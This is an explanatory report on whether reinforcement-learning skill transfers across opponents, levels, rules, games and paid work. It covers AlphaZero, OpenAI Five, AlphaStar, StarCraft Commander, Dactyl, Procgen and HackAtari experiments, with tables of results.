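# Can AI Trained on One Kind of Task Learn to Do Economically Useful Work? Transfer in Reinforcement Learning from Game Agents to Language-Model Agents

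## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to higher reward. Between 2016 and 2019, RL produced agents that beat champions at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II but could do almost nothing else. They lacked transfer, which is the use of a skill learned on one task to perform a different task.

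The question is how far a system's skill at one set of tasks can transfer to paid work that never appeared in its training, such as preparing a client's accounts or drawing up plans for a house. If the skill doesn't transfer, each kind of work needs its own training. That would be expensive, because training by reward needs a simulated setting in which the system can try things and get a score. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such settings as costly to build, and as infeasible for some proprietary kinds of work.

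### Learning from reward, with Go as the example

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) translates board games into the vocabulary of RL. The situation on the board is the state, a move is an action, and the result at the end of the game is the reward. The agent chooses the moves. The environment is everything that responds to those moves, which in Go is the board, the rules and the opponent. One complete game is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return.

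The agent learns a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A lookup table could hold the policy for noughts and crosses, but Go has far too many positions, so researchers use a neural network instead. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is an example of this loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with random weights and no knowledge of Go except the rules. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a search procedure plays out possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet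 examined much. The search returns an improved set of move probabilities, and the program draws its move from these. At the end of the game, the rules determine a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's estimate closer to the actual score and its move probabilities closer to the search's. Over many games, moves that tend to win become more likely.

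AlphaZero learns all these games through self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play provides an opponent of matching strength at every stage without any human games. It also determines the training distribution, the set of positions the agent encounters and how often each comes up. Anything outside that range is out-of-distribution.

A strong Go program can play well from positions that never came up in its training, since almost every game soon reaches one. RL researchers long used "generalisation" to mean this ability to handle new states within a single, unchanged task. This report uses "transfer" for cases where something about the task itself changes.

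### General methods and general agents

The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper accurately describes the learning algorithm, but not the trained networks. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same type of network and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but they trained a separate instance from scratch for each game, so each game had its own set of weights. As Plaat points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. It would also have to be altered to accept a Go position, because the chess version takes its input as 119 grids of data and the Go version as 17.

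So AlphaZero is a general method that people can apply to many tasks, starting afresh on each. The early deep-learning agents for Atari video games were general in the same way. According to *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), they used one algorithm for all the games but needed separate training and settings for each.

A general agent, by contrast, is one trained system that can do many tasks without further training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) formally states the aim as a single policy that earns high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks. Such a policy usually needs the goal as an extra input, because cooking and cleaning require different actions in the same kitchen. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, DeepMind's Gato, a single network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption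 images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Even a general agent need not show any transfer. Gato was trained on 604 distinct tasks, so its competence at those tasks shows how much one network can learn, but testing whether its skills carry over requires a task it was not trained on. There are therefore two routes to broad ability. The task-based approach trains a system specifically for each task that people want done, while the generalisation-based approach trains on some tasks and relies on reusing the skills elsewhere with little or no further training. Either approach could produce an agent that does many tasks, and a list of those tasks would not be enough to tell which one was used.

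### Five distances of transfer

The claim that a program "generalises" can mean that it copes with a rearranged maze or that it can take over someone's job. A scale of five distances helps distinguish such claims.

1. A new opponent. The rules, the board and the goal stay as they were, and only the other player's style changes. A Go program that has played nothing but copies of itself faces a person who opens with moves no copy would choose.

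2. A new level. The game is the same but the layout is new. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a program generates each level from a number called a seed. The standard test trains an agent on 200 levels and scores it on the full range. Drone racing offers a less forgiving case. In an experiment from *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a policy learned to fly one track whose first turn went right. On an unseen track it turned right again, wrongly, and crashed.

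3. Altered rules. The goal survives, but actions have different effects. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats changes in gravity and friction this way, with the reward unchanged.

4. A different game. Goals, pieces and legal moves all change, as from chess to Go. For agents built on language models, which act by writing text, the counterpart is a new domain. Liu and colleagues give shopping followed by mathematical problem solving as an example. Going from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay they count as staying in the same domain, which puts it nearer to a new level.

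5. Paid work. The agent goes from any of the above to a job that a customer or employer would pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected real examples from freelancers, among them projects in architecture, product design and data analysis.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates harder or easier tasks within one environment from unseen environments, where background knowledge, observations and available actions all differ. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. It pairs each training problem with four increasingly distant ones: the same problem in another programming language, the same underlying problem with a completely new story, a different problem that calls for the same family of algorithm, and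 an unrelated problem. All of these are competitive programming problems, so even the most distant is closer to the training problem than Go is to chess.

The five distances are ordered by how much of the task changes, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. An unfamiliar opponent, for example, may be harder to handle than an unfamiliar level. Even on the carefully built programming scale, the gains from RL did not shrink at every step. In one comparison they were 38, 14, 8 and 12 percentage points from nearest to farthest, so RL helped slightly more on unrelated problems than on problems from the same family.

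Tests of transfer also differ in how much training the agent gets on the new task. Zero-shot transfer means performance on the new task with no further training on it. An agent that needs a week of practice in a new game may still be using what it learned earlier, but that is a weaker result, and it requires a comparison with an agent that gets the same week of practice without the earlier training.

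### The formal setting

The standard reference for zero-shot tests is a survey by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its starting point is the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an RL task. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. (Bare Go positions fail this condition, because the rules forbid certain repetitions and the player therefore has to know what came before.)

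One such process describes one task, but transfer involves a family of tasks. A contextual Markov decision process describes such a family by splitting the state into two parts, (c, s′). The underlying state s′ changes during an episode, like the position of a character in a maze. The context c stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. In Procgen, c is the seed that determines the level, and in a physics simulation it might be a pair of numbers for gravity and friction. The context can affect the starting state, the effects of actions, what the agent observes and what earns reward, but the set of actions is the same in every context.

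A transfer problem then consists of two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. The agent practises on the first, and its score is its expected return on the second. During testing, it is allowed to adapt within an episode, for instance by noticing after a few steps that the floor is slippery, but it cannot carry lessons from one episode to the next.

The generalisation gap measures how much the agent loses on the way:

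gap(π) = average return of π on the training contexts − average return of π on the test contexts

In an example game, a cart collects parcels in a maze. Each maze has ten parcels, worth one point each. Two mazes are for training and two others are for testing. All the numbers below are invented.

| Policy | Training mazes | Test mazes | Training average | Test average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
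| A | 10, 8 | 9, 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Random moves | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cart that moves at random does best on the gap alone, because it has no skill to lose. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at the test return, which is best for A, and using the gap as a supplement. They allow that someone might still prefer a policy like B for use in a new setting, because its training score better predicts how it will do there. The gap can also mislead if the test mazes are easier than the training mazes, because it then shrinks or turns negative even if no skill has carried over.

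The relationship between the training and test contexts matters as much as the score. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which, during training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a way the agent has never met. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 goes outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard RL policy to behave correctly there. Success would need something extra, such as knowledge from related environments or built-in assumptions about what can vary. They add that improving "generalisation" without naming the kind is an underspecified goal, since a change that helps with one kind of variation may hurt with another.

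New levels and altered rules fit this formalism. A new opponent fits if one treats the other player as part of the environment, although the survey leaves such work out because the methods tend to differ. A different game fits less well, because placing a stone and moving a bishop belong to different sets of actions. Language-model agents formally avoid this problem because every action is a string of text, but the commands that a shopping site accepts are still useless in a chess program. For paid work the gap is meaningless, because subtracting a client's verdict on a set of floor plans from a score in parcels gives no usable number. Researchers therefore have to measure performance on the work itself.

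### Economically useful work and open-ended work

Work is economically useful, in the sense used here, if someone would pay for the result. Two common measures of its value are wages and prices. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks from OpenAI, uses wages. It covers the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each task is valued at the time an expert needs multiplied by the median hourly wage. Mazeika and colleagues used prices, recording what each freelance project had cost and how long it had taken. The medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. A price is closer to a market test, but most salaried work is never priced separately, so wages are the better guide to its value.

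Paid work also has to meet a minimum standard. The *Remote Labor Index* tests whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable as the commissioned work. A nearly correct set of building plans may be worth nothing, whereas a game score can give an agent credit for partial progress.

Open-endedness is a separate property from economic usefulness. Work is open-ended when its goals, methods and standards are not fully fixed in advance and change as it proceeds. Go is at the opposite extreme because its rules define winning before the game starts. Filling in a tax form from complete records is useful but barely open-ended. Running a small firm's marketing for a year is both useful and open-ended, because the owner changes her mind after seeing the first drafts and nobody knows for months whether a campaign worked.

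The two benchmarks leave out several things that make work open-ended. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task into the instructions, and acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real life. They also exclude tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues exclude projects that require human interaction, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also found that detailed checklists were often not enough to determine whether a project was complete, because a design could satisfy the items on the list and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore used human evaluators, who judged each deliverable as a whole.

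This makes open-ended work hard to fit into the formal setting, where the context, and with it the rule for reward, stays fixed throughout an episode. One can move the changing goal into the underlying state s′, and the mathematics still works. But someone must then specify beforehand how the owner's wishes will change and how each version of them turns into a reward, and in open-ended work nobody has that information at the start.

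## 2016 to 2019: Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents and the limits of their skill

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in a match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that no program had beaten a Go world champion before, and that many experts had thought it was still a decade away. Over the next three years, DeepMind and OpenAI applied RL to games with hidden information and thousands of decisions per match. Each new agent mastered its game, but the agents differed considerably in how well they coped with changes, and researchers tested this more carefully for some agents than for others.

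### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's network first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver and colleagues then had to remove some assumptions specific to Go to create AlphaZero, which could also learn chess and shogi. The rules of Go stay the same if the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned every training position into eight. This did not work for chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero dropped it. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws, which AlphaGo Zero had ignored.

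Training was quick, given enough hardware. For each game, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the self-play games and 64 newer ones trained the network. The chess network overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. The shogi network overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours, and the Go network took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In 100-game matches, the fully trained networks won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, lost only eight to Elmo, and won 60 to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. When training from scratch takes a day at most, there is little practical reason to carry anything over from one game to the next.

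These matches are evidence of transfer to new opponents. AlphaZero had only played itself, and Stockfish plays very differently, examining 70 million positions per second compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because AlphaZero had found all twelve by itself and played them often in training. Strength against normal opponents also did not guarantee strength against strange ones, since researchers later beat strong Go programs with deliberately unusual play.

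Each trained network could still play only one game. Plaat suggests that if anything about AlphaZero is general beyond the algorithm, it is probably the network's structure, since the same structure could learn all three games.

### OpenAI Five: training and results

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

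The agent, OpenAI Five, is a neural network with about 159 million weights, most of them in a component that serves as memory. Five copies of the network each control one hero. Each copy receives about 16,000 values describing the game, such as the health and position of every visible unit, instead of the picture on the screen. OpenAI's main contribution was to run an existing training algorithm at a much larger scale. The reward counted winning and smaller achievements such as collecting resources, minus the opposing team's reward. The agent did not learn to buy items, choose the order in which heroes gain abilities, or control the courier that delivers purchases, because programmers wrote fixed rules for these.

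The agent played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. An agent that plays only its latest version may forget how to beat strategies it no longer encounters. The team also randomised the heroes, their starting strength and items, because human opponents would create situations that ordinary self-play might not.

In August 2018, a version of OpenAI Five with about 10,000 years of play lost both its games at The International, Dota's main annual tournament. By April 2019, OpenAI reported, the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months and used 800 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to nil. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation.

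Berner and colleagues acknowledged that two games against one team are little evidence of how an agent copes with unfamiliar styles. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI therefore let the public play against the agent in an event called the Arena. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them right after the choice of heroes. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0%, with 4,075 wins and 42 losses.

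According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one team won ten games against OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, almost a quarter of all the human wins. This suggests that the agent had a weakness this team could exploit repeatedly, though evidently thousands of others could not easily do the same. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, reports that the OG player N0tail expected his team to take at least one game out of five and to win "very very reliably" after fifty games. OpenAI retired the agent from competition, so his prediction was never tested.

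OpenAI Five could also control some of a team's heroes while humans controlled the others, even though copies of the same network had controlled every hero in training. This was zero-shot transfer, because the agent had no further training and human teammates make choices that a copy would not. The researchers had considered a mixed match at the 2018 tournament but assumed that it would take dedicated training. There is little evidence of how well the mixed teams worked. Testers reported feeling supported and enjoying the games, but OpenAI gives no comparison with an all-human team or with an agent trained for cooperation.

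### New heroes

OpenAI Five played 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, without certain items that let a player control several units at once. A new hero is a much smaller change than a new game, because the map, the goal and most of the rules stay the same. But the hero has different abilities, which also combine differently with those of other heroes.

Training slowed very little when OpenAI increased the number of heroes from 5 to 18. OpenAI then spent several weeks training the agent with pools of up to 25. With the added heroes, the agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI had not established why. It guessed that the network was too small, that the larger pool required better matching of opponents, or that the new heroes needed more training time to catch up with the old ones. The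 final version had 17 heroes instead of 18 because OpenAI removed Lich after a game update substantially changed his abilities.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports in an appendix that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. This seems more encouraging, but the evaluation games used only the smallest set of heroes. The experiment therefore measured how much the extra heroes slowed progress with a few familiar ones, and didn't test how well the agent played the other 75. It also covered only early training, while the trouble with 25 heroes came in the last stretch before professional level.

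Later work made larger pools of heroes practical by changing the training method. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from the game company Tencent, describes an agent for Honor of Kings, a game in the same genre as Dota 2. With a pool of ten heroes, the agent quickly reached professional level. For pools of 20 and 40, Tencent compared OpenAI's method of picking heroes at random with a staged method, in which several networks first learn smaller sets of heroes and a single network then learns to imitate them all. The staged method did significantly better, but it is still the task-based approach, because the agent practises with every hero it will later play.

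### Surgery: carrying weights across changes

During the ten months of training, the publisher released new versions of Dota 2 with altered rules, and OpenAI gave the network new inputs and more actions to control. Researchers would normally have restarted from random weights after each change. OpenAI instead successfully carried over the old weights more than twenty times, using a set of techniques it called surgery.

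When only the network changes, the aim is for the new policy to behave exactly like the old one at the start. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes z = W₂y, where the W's are tables of weights. To make the first layer larger, surgery gives its new units random weights R and r, and gives the connections from those units to the next layer a weight of zero. The next layer's output is then

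ẑ = W₂y + 0 · (Rx + r) = z

so the agent plays as before. If the new units turn out to be useful, training moves the zeros to other values. A new input works in the same way. When the team added the time until certain monsters appear, the agent at first ignored this number and then learned to use it. Doubling the memory component, which took the network from 44 million weights to 157 million, allowed no exact solution, so the team filled the new connections with random values small enough not to weaken play.

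A change in the rules offers no such guarantee, because the same action may now have a different effect. The old policy usually still played well enough to adapt with more training. Where possible, the team phased a change in, from 0% of training games to 100%. When the agent was instead suddenly given control of "buyback" (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately), it used the action badly. Both sides in self-play made the same mistakes, so the agent adjusted the rest of its strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and its overall skill fell.

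In the most striking case, OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. That was too little time to train a new agent, but at an average rate of 250 years of play per day, the existing agent still got about 2,000 years of practice. Surgery therefore provides evidence that skill survives altered rules if the agent can keep training, but little evidence of how well the agent would have played on the first day.

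Surgery also had a drawback, because OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that an agent trained from scratch could reach. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights on the final set-up. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Surgery still made sense for the project, since restarting after each of twenty changes would by a simple estimate have taken 40 months, and the final set-up depended on lessons from the long run. But Rerun's success makes it harder to claim that accumulated experience was an advantage in itself.

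### AlphaStar: imitation and the league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and direct armies on a map they can only partly see. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game. At each step, AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions, far too many for random trial and error to discover a plan that takes thousands of correct steps.

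AlphaStar therefore began with imitation. A network learned to predict the actions of human players from recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. RL then improved the network, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy learned by imitation and, in some games, a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, while an agent that used human data in all these ways reached 1,540.

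Ordinary self-play had a further problem, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, without ever getting better. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in similar circles. DeepMind's answer was a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents train to beat everyone in the league, including past versions, and meet the opponents that beat them more often.
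- Main exploiters train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter can help train another agent by repeating one attack that the agent cannot stop, even if the exploiter is not a good all-round player. The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

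DeepMind then entered the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with ratings above those of 99.8% of ranked players. Each main agent could play against any race but only as one, so DeepMind used three separately trained networks even within a single game. The results don't show whether skill at playing Protoss would have helped an agent play Zerg.

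As Vinyals and colleagues point out, anonymous matches do not directly measure how an agent performs when a person plays it repeatedly to find its flaws, but even these matches revealed some. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies in the replays DeepMind released. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar was slow to respond because it rarely sent units to scout.

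The league was meant to find this sort of weakness. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's training, they found that the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They guess that as the main agent gets stronger, a freely exploring exploiter becomes less likely to find a weakness by chance. They instead assigned exploiters particular human strategies to perfect, and rewarded agents for scouting. In matches between Protoss players, the resulting agent won 35 of its 65 games against four professionals, three of whom played it twenty times each. That is a high standard of play, but the results are much closer to even than one might expect from AlphaStar's ranking.

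### SCC: one map and one match-up

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence from this line of work that an agent's skill can extend beyond its training. The project followed AlphaStar's general recipe with roughly a tenth of the computation or less. Its agent, StarCraft Commander, always played Terran. It first learned by imitating about 105,000 human games in which Terran players faced all three races. The RL stage was much narrower, using a single map, Triton, and only Terran opponents.

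Because the stages differ in this way, their results can show whether the gains from RL carried over. The researchers tested the agent before and after RL against the game's strongest built-in opponent, which cheats by seeing the whole map and gathering resources faster. Each figure is the agent's win percentage over 100 games.

| Map | Against Terran, before → after RL | Against Protoss, before → after RL | Against Zerg, before → after RL |
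|---|---|---|---|
| Triton (used in RL) | 29 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 11 → 99 |
| KairosJunction (not used in RL) | 38 → 100 | 21 → 100 | 23 → 96 |
| Catalyst (in neither stage) | 19 → 99 | 8 → 100 | 9 → 96 |

The bottom right cell shows the agent's win rate on a map it had never seen, against a race it had not faced in RL. That rate rose from 9% to 96%, so practice on one map against one race taught the agent skills that were useful elsewhere.

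It is unclear how much this proves. The agent had already learned the basics of playing against Protoss and Zerg from human games. Its opponents in the test were scripted programs, which do not search for weaknesses as a person would, and so many scores were near 100 that the test could not show whether the agent was weaker outside its main training conditions. StarCraft Commander beat two professional champions by two games to nil each, but Wang and colleagues held all the matches against humans on Triton, with Terran on both sides, so it is unknown whether the agent would have beaten a professional Zerg player on Catalyst.

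### The robot hand that shared Dota's training system

In July 2018, OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that turns a block in a human-like robot hand until a chosen side faces the right way. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes it as learning with "the same general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm and code as OpenAI Five". Dactyl learned from scratch, without any Dota weights, so skill at Dota did not help it control the hand. The two projects shared Rapid, the software that runs many simulations at once and updates the network from the results, but the network design, environment and training settings were all different. People reused a method, as they did for AlphaZero's three board games.

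Dactyl did achieve a different kind of transfer. It trained entirely in simulation and then controlled a physical hand with no further training, even though the simulator only roughly matched real physics. To achieve this, OpenAI randomly varied properties such as friction during training, so the policy had to work under many versions of physics. With motion tracking, a policy trained this way made a median of 13 successful rotations in a row on the real hand, compared with zero for a policy trained without the variation. The variation raised the simulated experience needed from about 3 years to about 100.

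OpenAI trained a new policy for an octagonal prism, and the variations it had designed for the block worked well again. A policy for a sphere managed only a few successes in a row, perhaps because OpenAI had not varied the properties that affect rolling. The choice of what to vary therefore depended on human knowledge of the task, and it carried over only to objects that behaved similarly.

### How far along the five distances

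There is more evidence for transfer to new opponents than for any other kind of transfer. AlphaZero won its matches against other programs, OpenAI Five won almost all its public games, and AlphaStar earned a higher rating than nearly all human players, though none of them had trained against these opponents. But a win rate or a rating averages over the strategies that opponents use. An agent can score very well and still lose to particular strategies, as the Cannon Rush and the team with ten Arena wins show.

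The evidence on new levels comes from StarCraft Commander, which had impressive results on other maps, but only against scripted opponents. When rules changed, OpenAI Five adapted to new versions of Dota 2 with further training. Dactyl adapted to altered rules without further training, but its designers had anticipated the change and widened the training distribution to cover it. Neither case shows an agent handling an unforeseen rule change without further training.

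No trained network from these projects played a different game. Silver and colleagues started every AlphaZero run from random weights, so their results cannot show whether a network trained on chess would have learned Go faster than an untrained one. There is some reason to doubt that it would have, because OpenAI Five needed weeks of practice to learn new heroes in Dota 2, a game it already played at a professional level.

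The agents were even further from doing paid work. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. This hypothesis concerns training a new agent for each contest, and its conditions exclude most jobs. An accountant, for example, does not compete against her client, and nobody can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a client's financial year in parallel.

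## 2018 to 2025: Tests on new levels, altered rules and unusual opponents

The champion agents of 2016 to 2019 faced changed conditions mostly by accident, when a publisher updated a game or an opponent did something unusual. From 2018, researchers measured transfer more directly by training agents under one set of conditions and scoring them under another. Agents often failed after changes that people handle easily, and some failed when the game became easier.

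### New levels: CoinRun and Procgen

In 2018, RL researchers usually scored an agent on the same levels it had practised on, so a high score could come from skill or from memorising which button to press at which moment. To tell the two apart, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with separate levels for training and testing.

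The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, its only source of reward, without touching an enemy or obstacle. As in Procgen, each level comes from a seed, and there are over four billion seeds, so the researchers could fix a set of training levels and still have plenty of new ones for testing. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. All nine trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers ran the experiment with both a small neural network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents solved, with the gap in percentage points.

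| Training levels | Small network, training → new levels | Gap | Deeper network, training → new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 → 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 → 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 → 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 → 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 → 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 → 98.3 | −0.2 |

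An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to nearly close the gap between training levels and new ones, and the small network needed about 16,000. Other tasks required even more training levels. In random mazes where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

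Cobbe and colleagues also tried methods that help image classifiers cope with new pictures, such as covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles. These improved results on new levels for agents trained on 500 levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods, presumably because a memorised sequence of moves is less useful when some moves are random.

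Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including one where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and another where a fish grows by eating smaller fish. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels again did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves. This suggests that what the agent learned on some levels helped it on others.

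In another experiment, the researchers imitated the usual way of training agents on Atari games. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and had to complete each one to reach the next. In most games it became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put levels in a random order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

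With enough variety in training, ordinary RL does produce skills that work on new levels. The test is fairly easy, though, because the same program generates both the training and test levels. Training also takes thousands of levels, which are easy to produce when a program can generate them. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, point out that training on so many levels may be impossible in real-world applications, and study what agents can learn from one or two levels instead.

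### Two training levels: the General Video Game AI competition

Their study grew out of an annual competition whose learning track began in 2017. For each of three games, entrants could train an agent on two levels, and the organisers scored it on three hidden ones. Each game's rules stayed the same, but the hidden levels had different layouts and could include new elements. According to Balla and colleagues, even the best agents did no better on the hidden levels than an agent that chose moves at random.

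The rankings mostly support this. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the results of two events in 2019 and one in 2020. At the first, the best entry beat the random player by 174 points to 158 and won 10 of its 180 games, while the random player won one. At the second, the random player came first because the ranking put average score ahead of wins, although it won 9 games and the runner-up won 20. In 2020, one of five entries beat the random player, and that entry used Hu and colleagues' own method. No entry at any of these events won more than 11% of its games.

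These results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the early years, some hidden levels had a different screen size from the training levels, which caused some learning programs to fail. The designers also drew the hidden levels separately, so those levels could look very different from the training levels. From 2020, the designers made each hidden level by modifying or combining training levels, sometimes by changing a single square. But three of the four losing entries in 2020 were designed to play at least one of the games at random, so their low scores are little evidence of what RL can do.

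Balla and colleagues ran a more careful test. They trained three versions of one algorithm on four games for 50 million frames each and scored the agents on all five levels of each game. In Missile Command, the player has to stop missiles before they hit cities. After training on the first two levels, the agents won nearly all their games on those levels and almost none on two of the three unseen ones. They always won on the third, which has more cities than missiles. The game has no randomness, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In a game based on Zelda, no agent ever won on a level it had not trained on.

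The exception was Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine that rescues divers, and wins by surviving. After training on the first two levels, the basic version of the algorithm won between 10% and 70% of its games on the unseen levels. The researchers then replaced the second training level with one in which some divers appear five times as often, and the agent won every game on all five levels. (This leaves out one of three training runs, which failed to learn the game.) The number of training levels was the same, so the choice of levels can matter a great deal.

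### Altered rules: the HackAtari study

Atari games have been the standard test of RL for over a decade, and by 2020 agents had outscored humans on all of them, but in the same games they had trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on versions altered with a tool called HackAtari. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs, which can recolour a character, freeze an enemy or move an obstacle.

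Earlier tests had often made games harder, which leaves it unclear whether a lower score shows a lack of transfer or just a more difficult task. Blüml and colleagues mostly made them easier. They took agents trained with six well-known algorithms, most of them for 200 million frames (about 39 days of continuous play), and tested them without further training on about 30 variations of 17 games. To compare games with different scoring systems, they calculated the relative change in score, after subtracting what random moves would earn:

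change = [(altered score − random score on altered game) − (original score − random score on original game)] ÷ |original score − random score on original game|

A change of 0% means the agent did equally well on both versions, and −100% means it did no better than choosing moves at random on the altered one.

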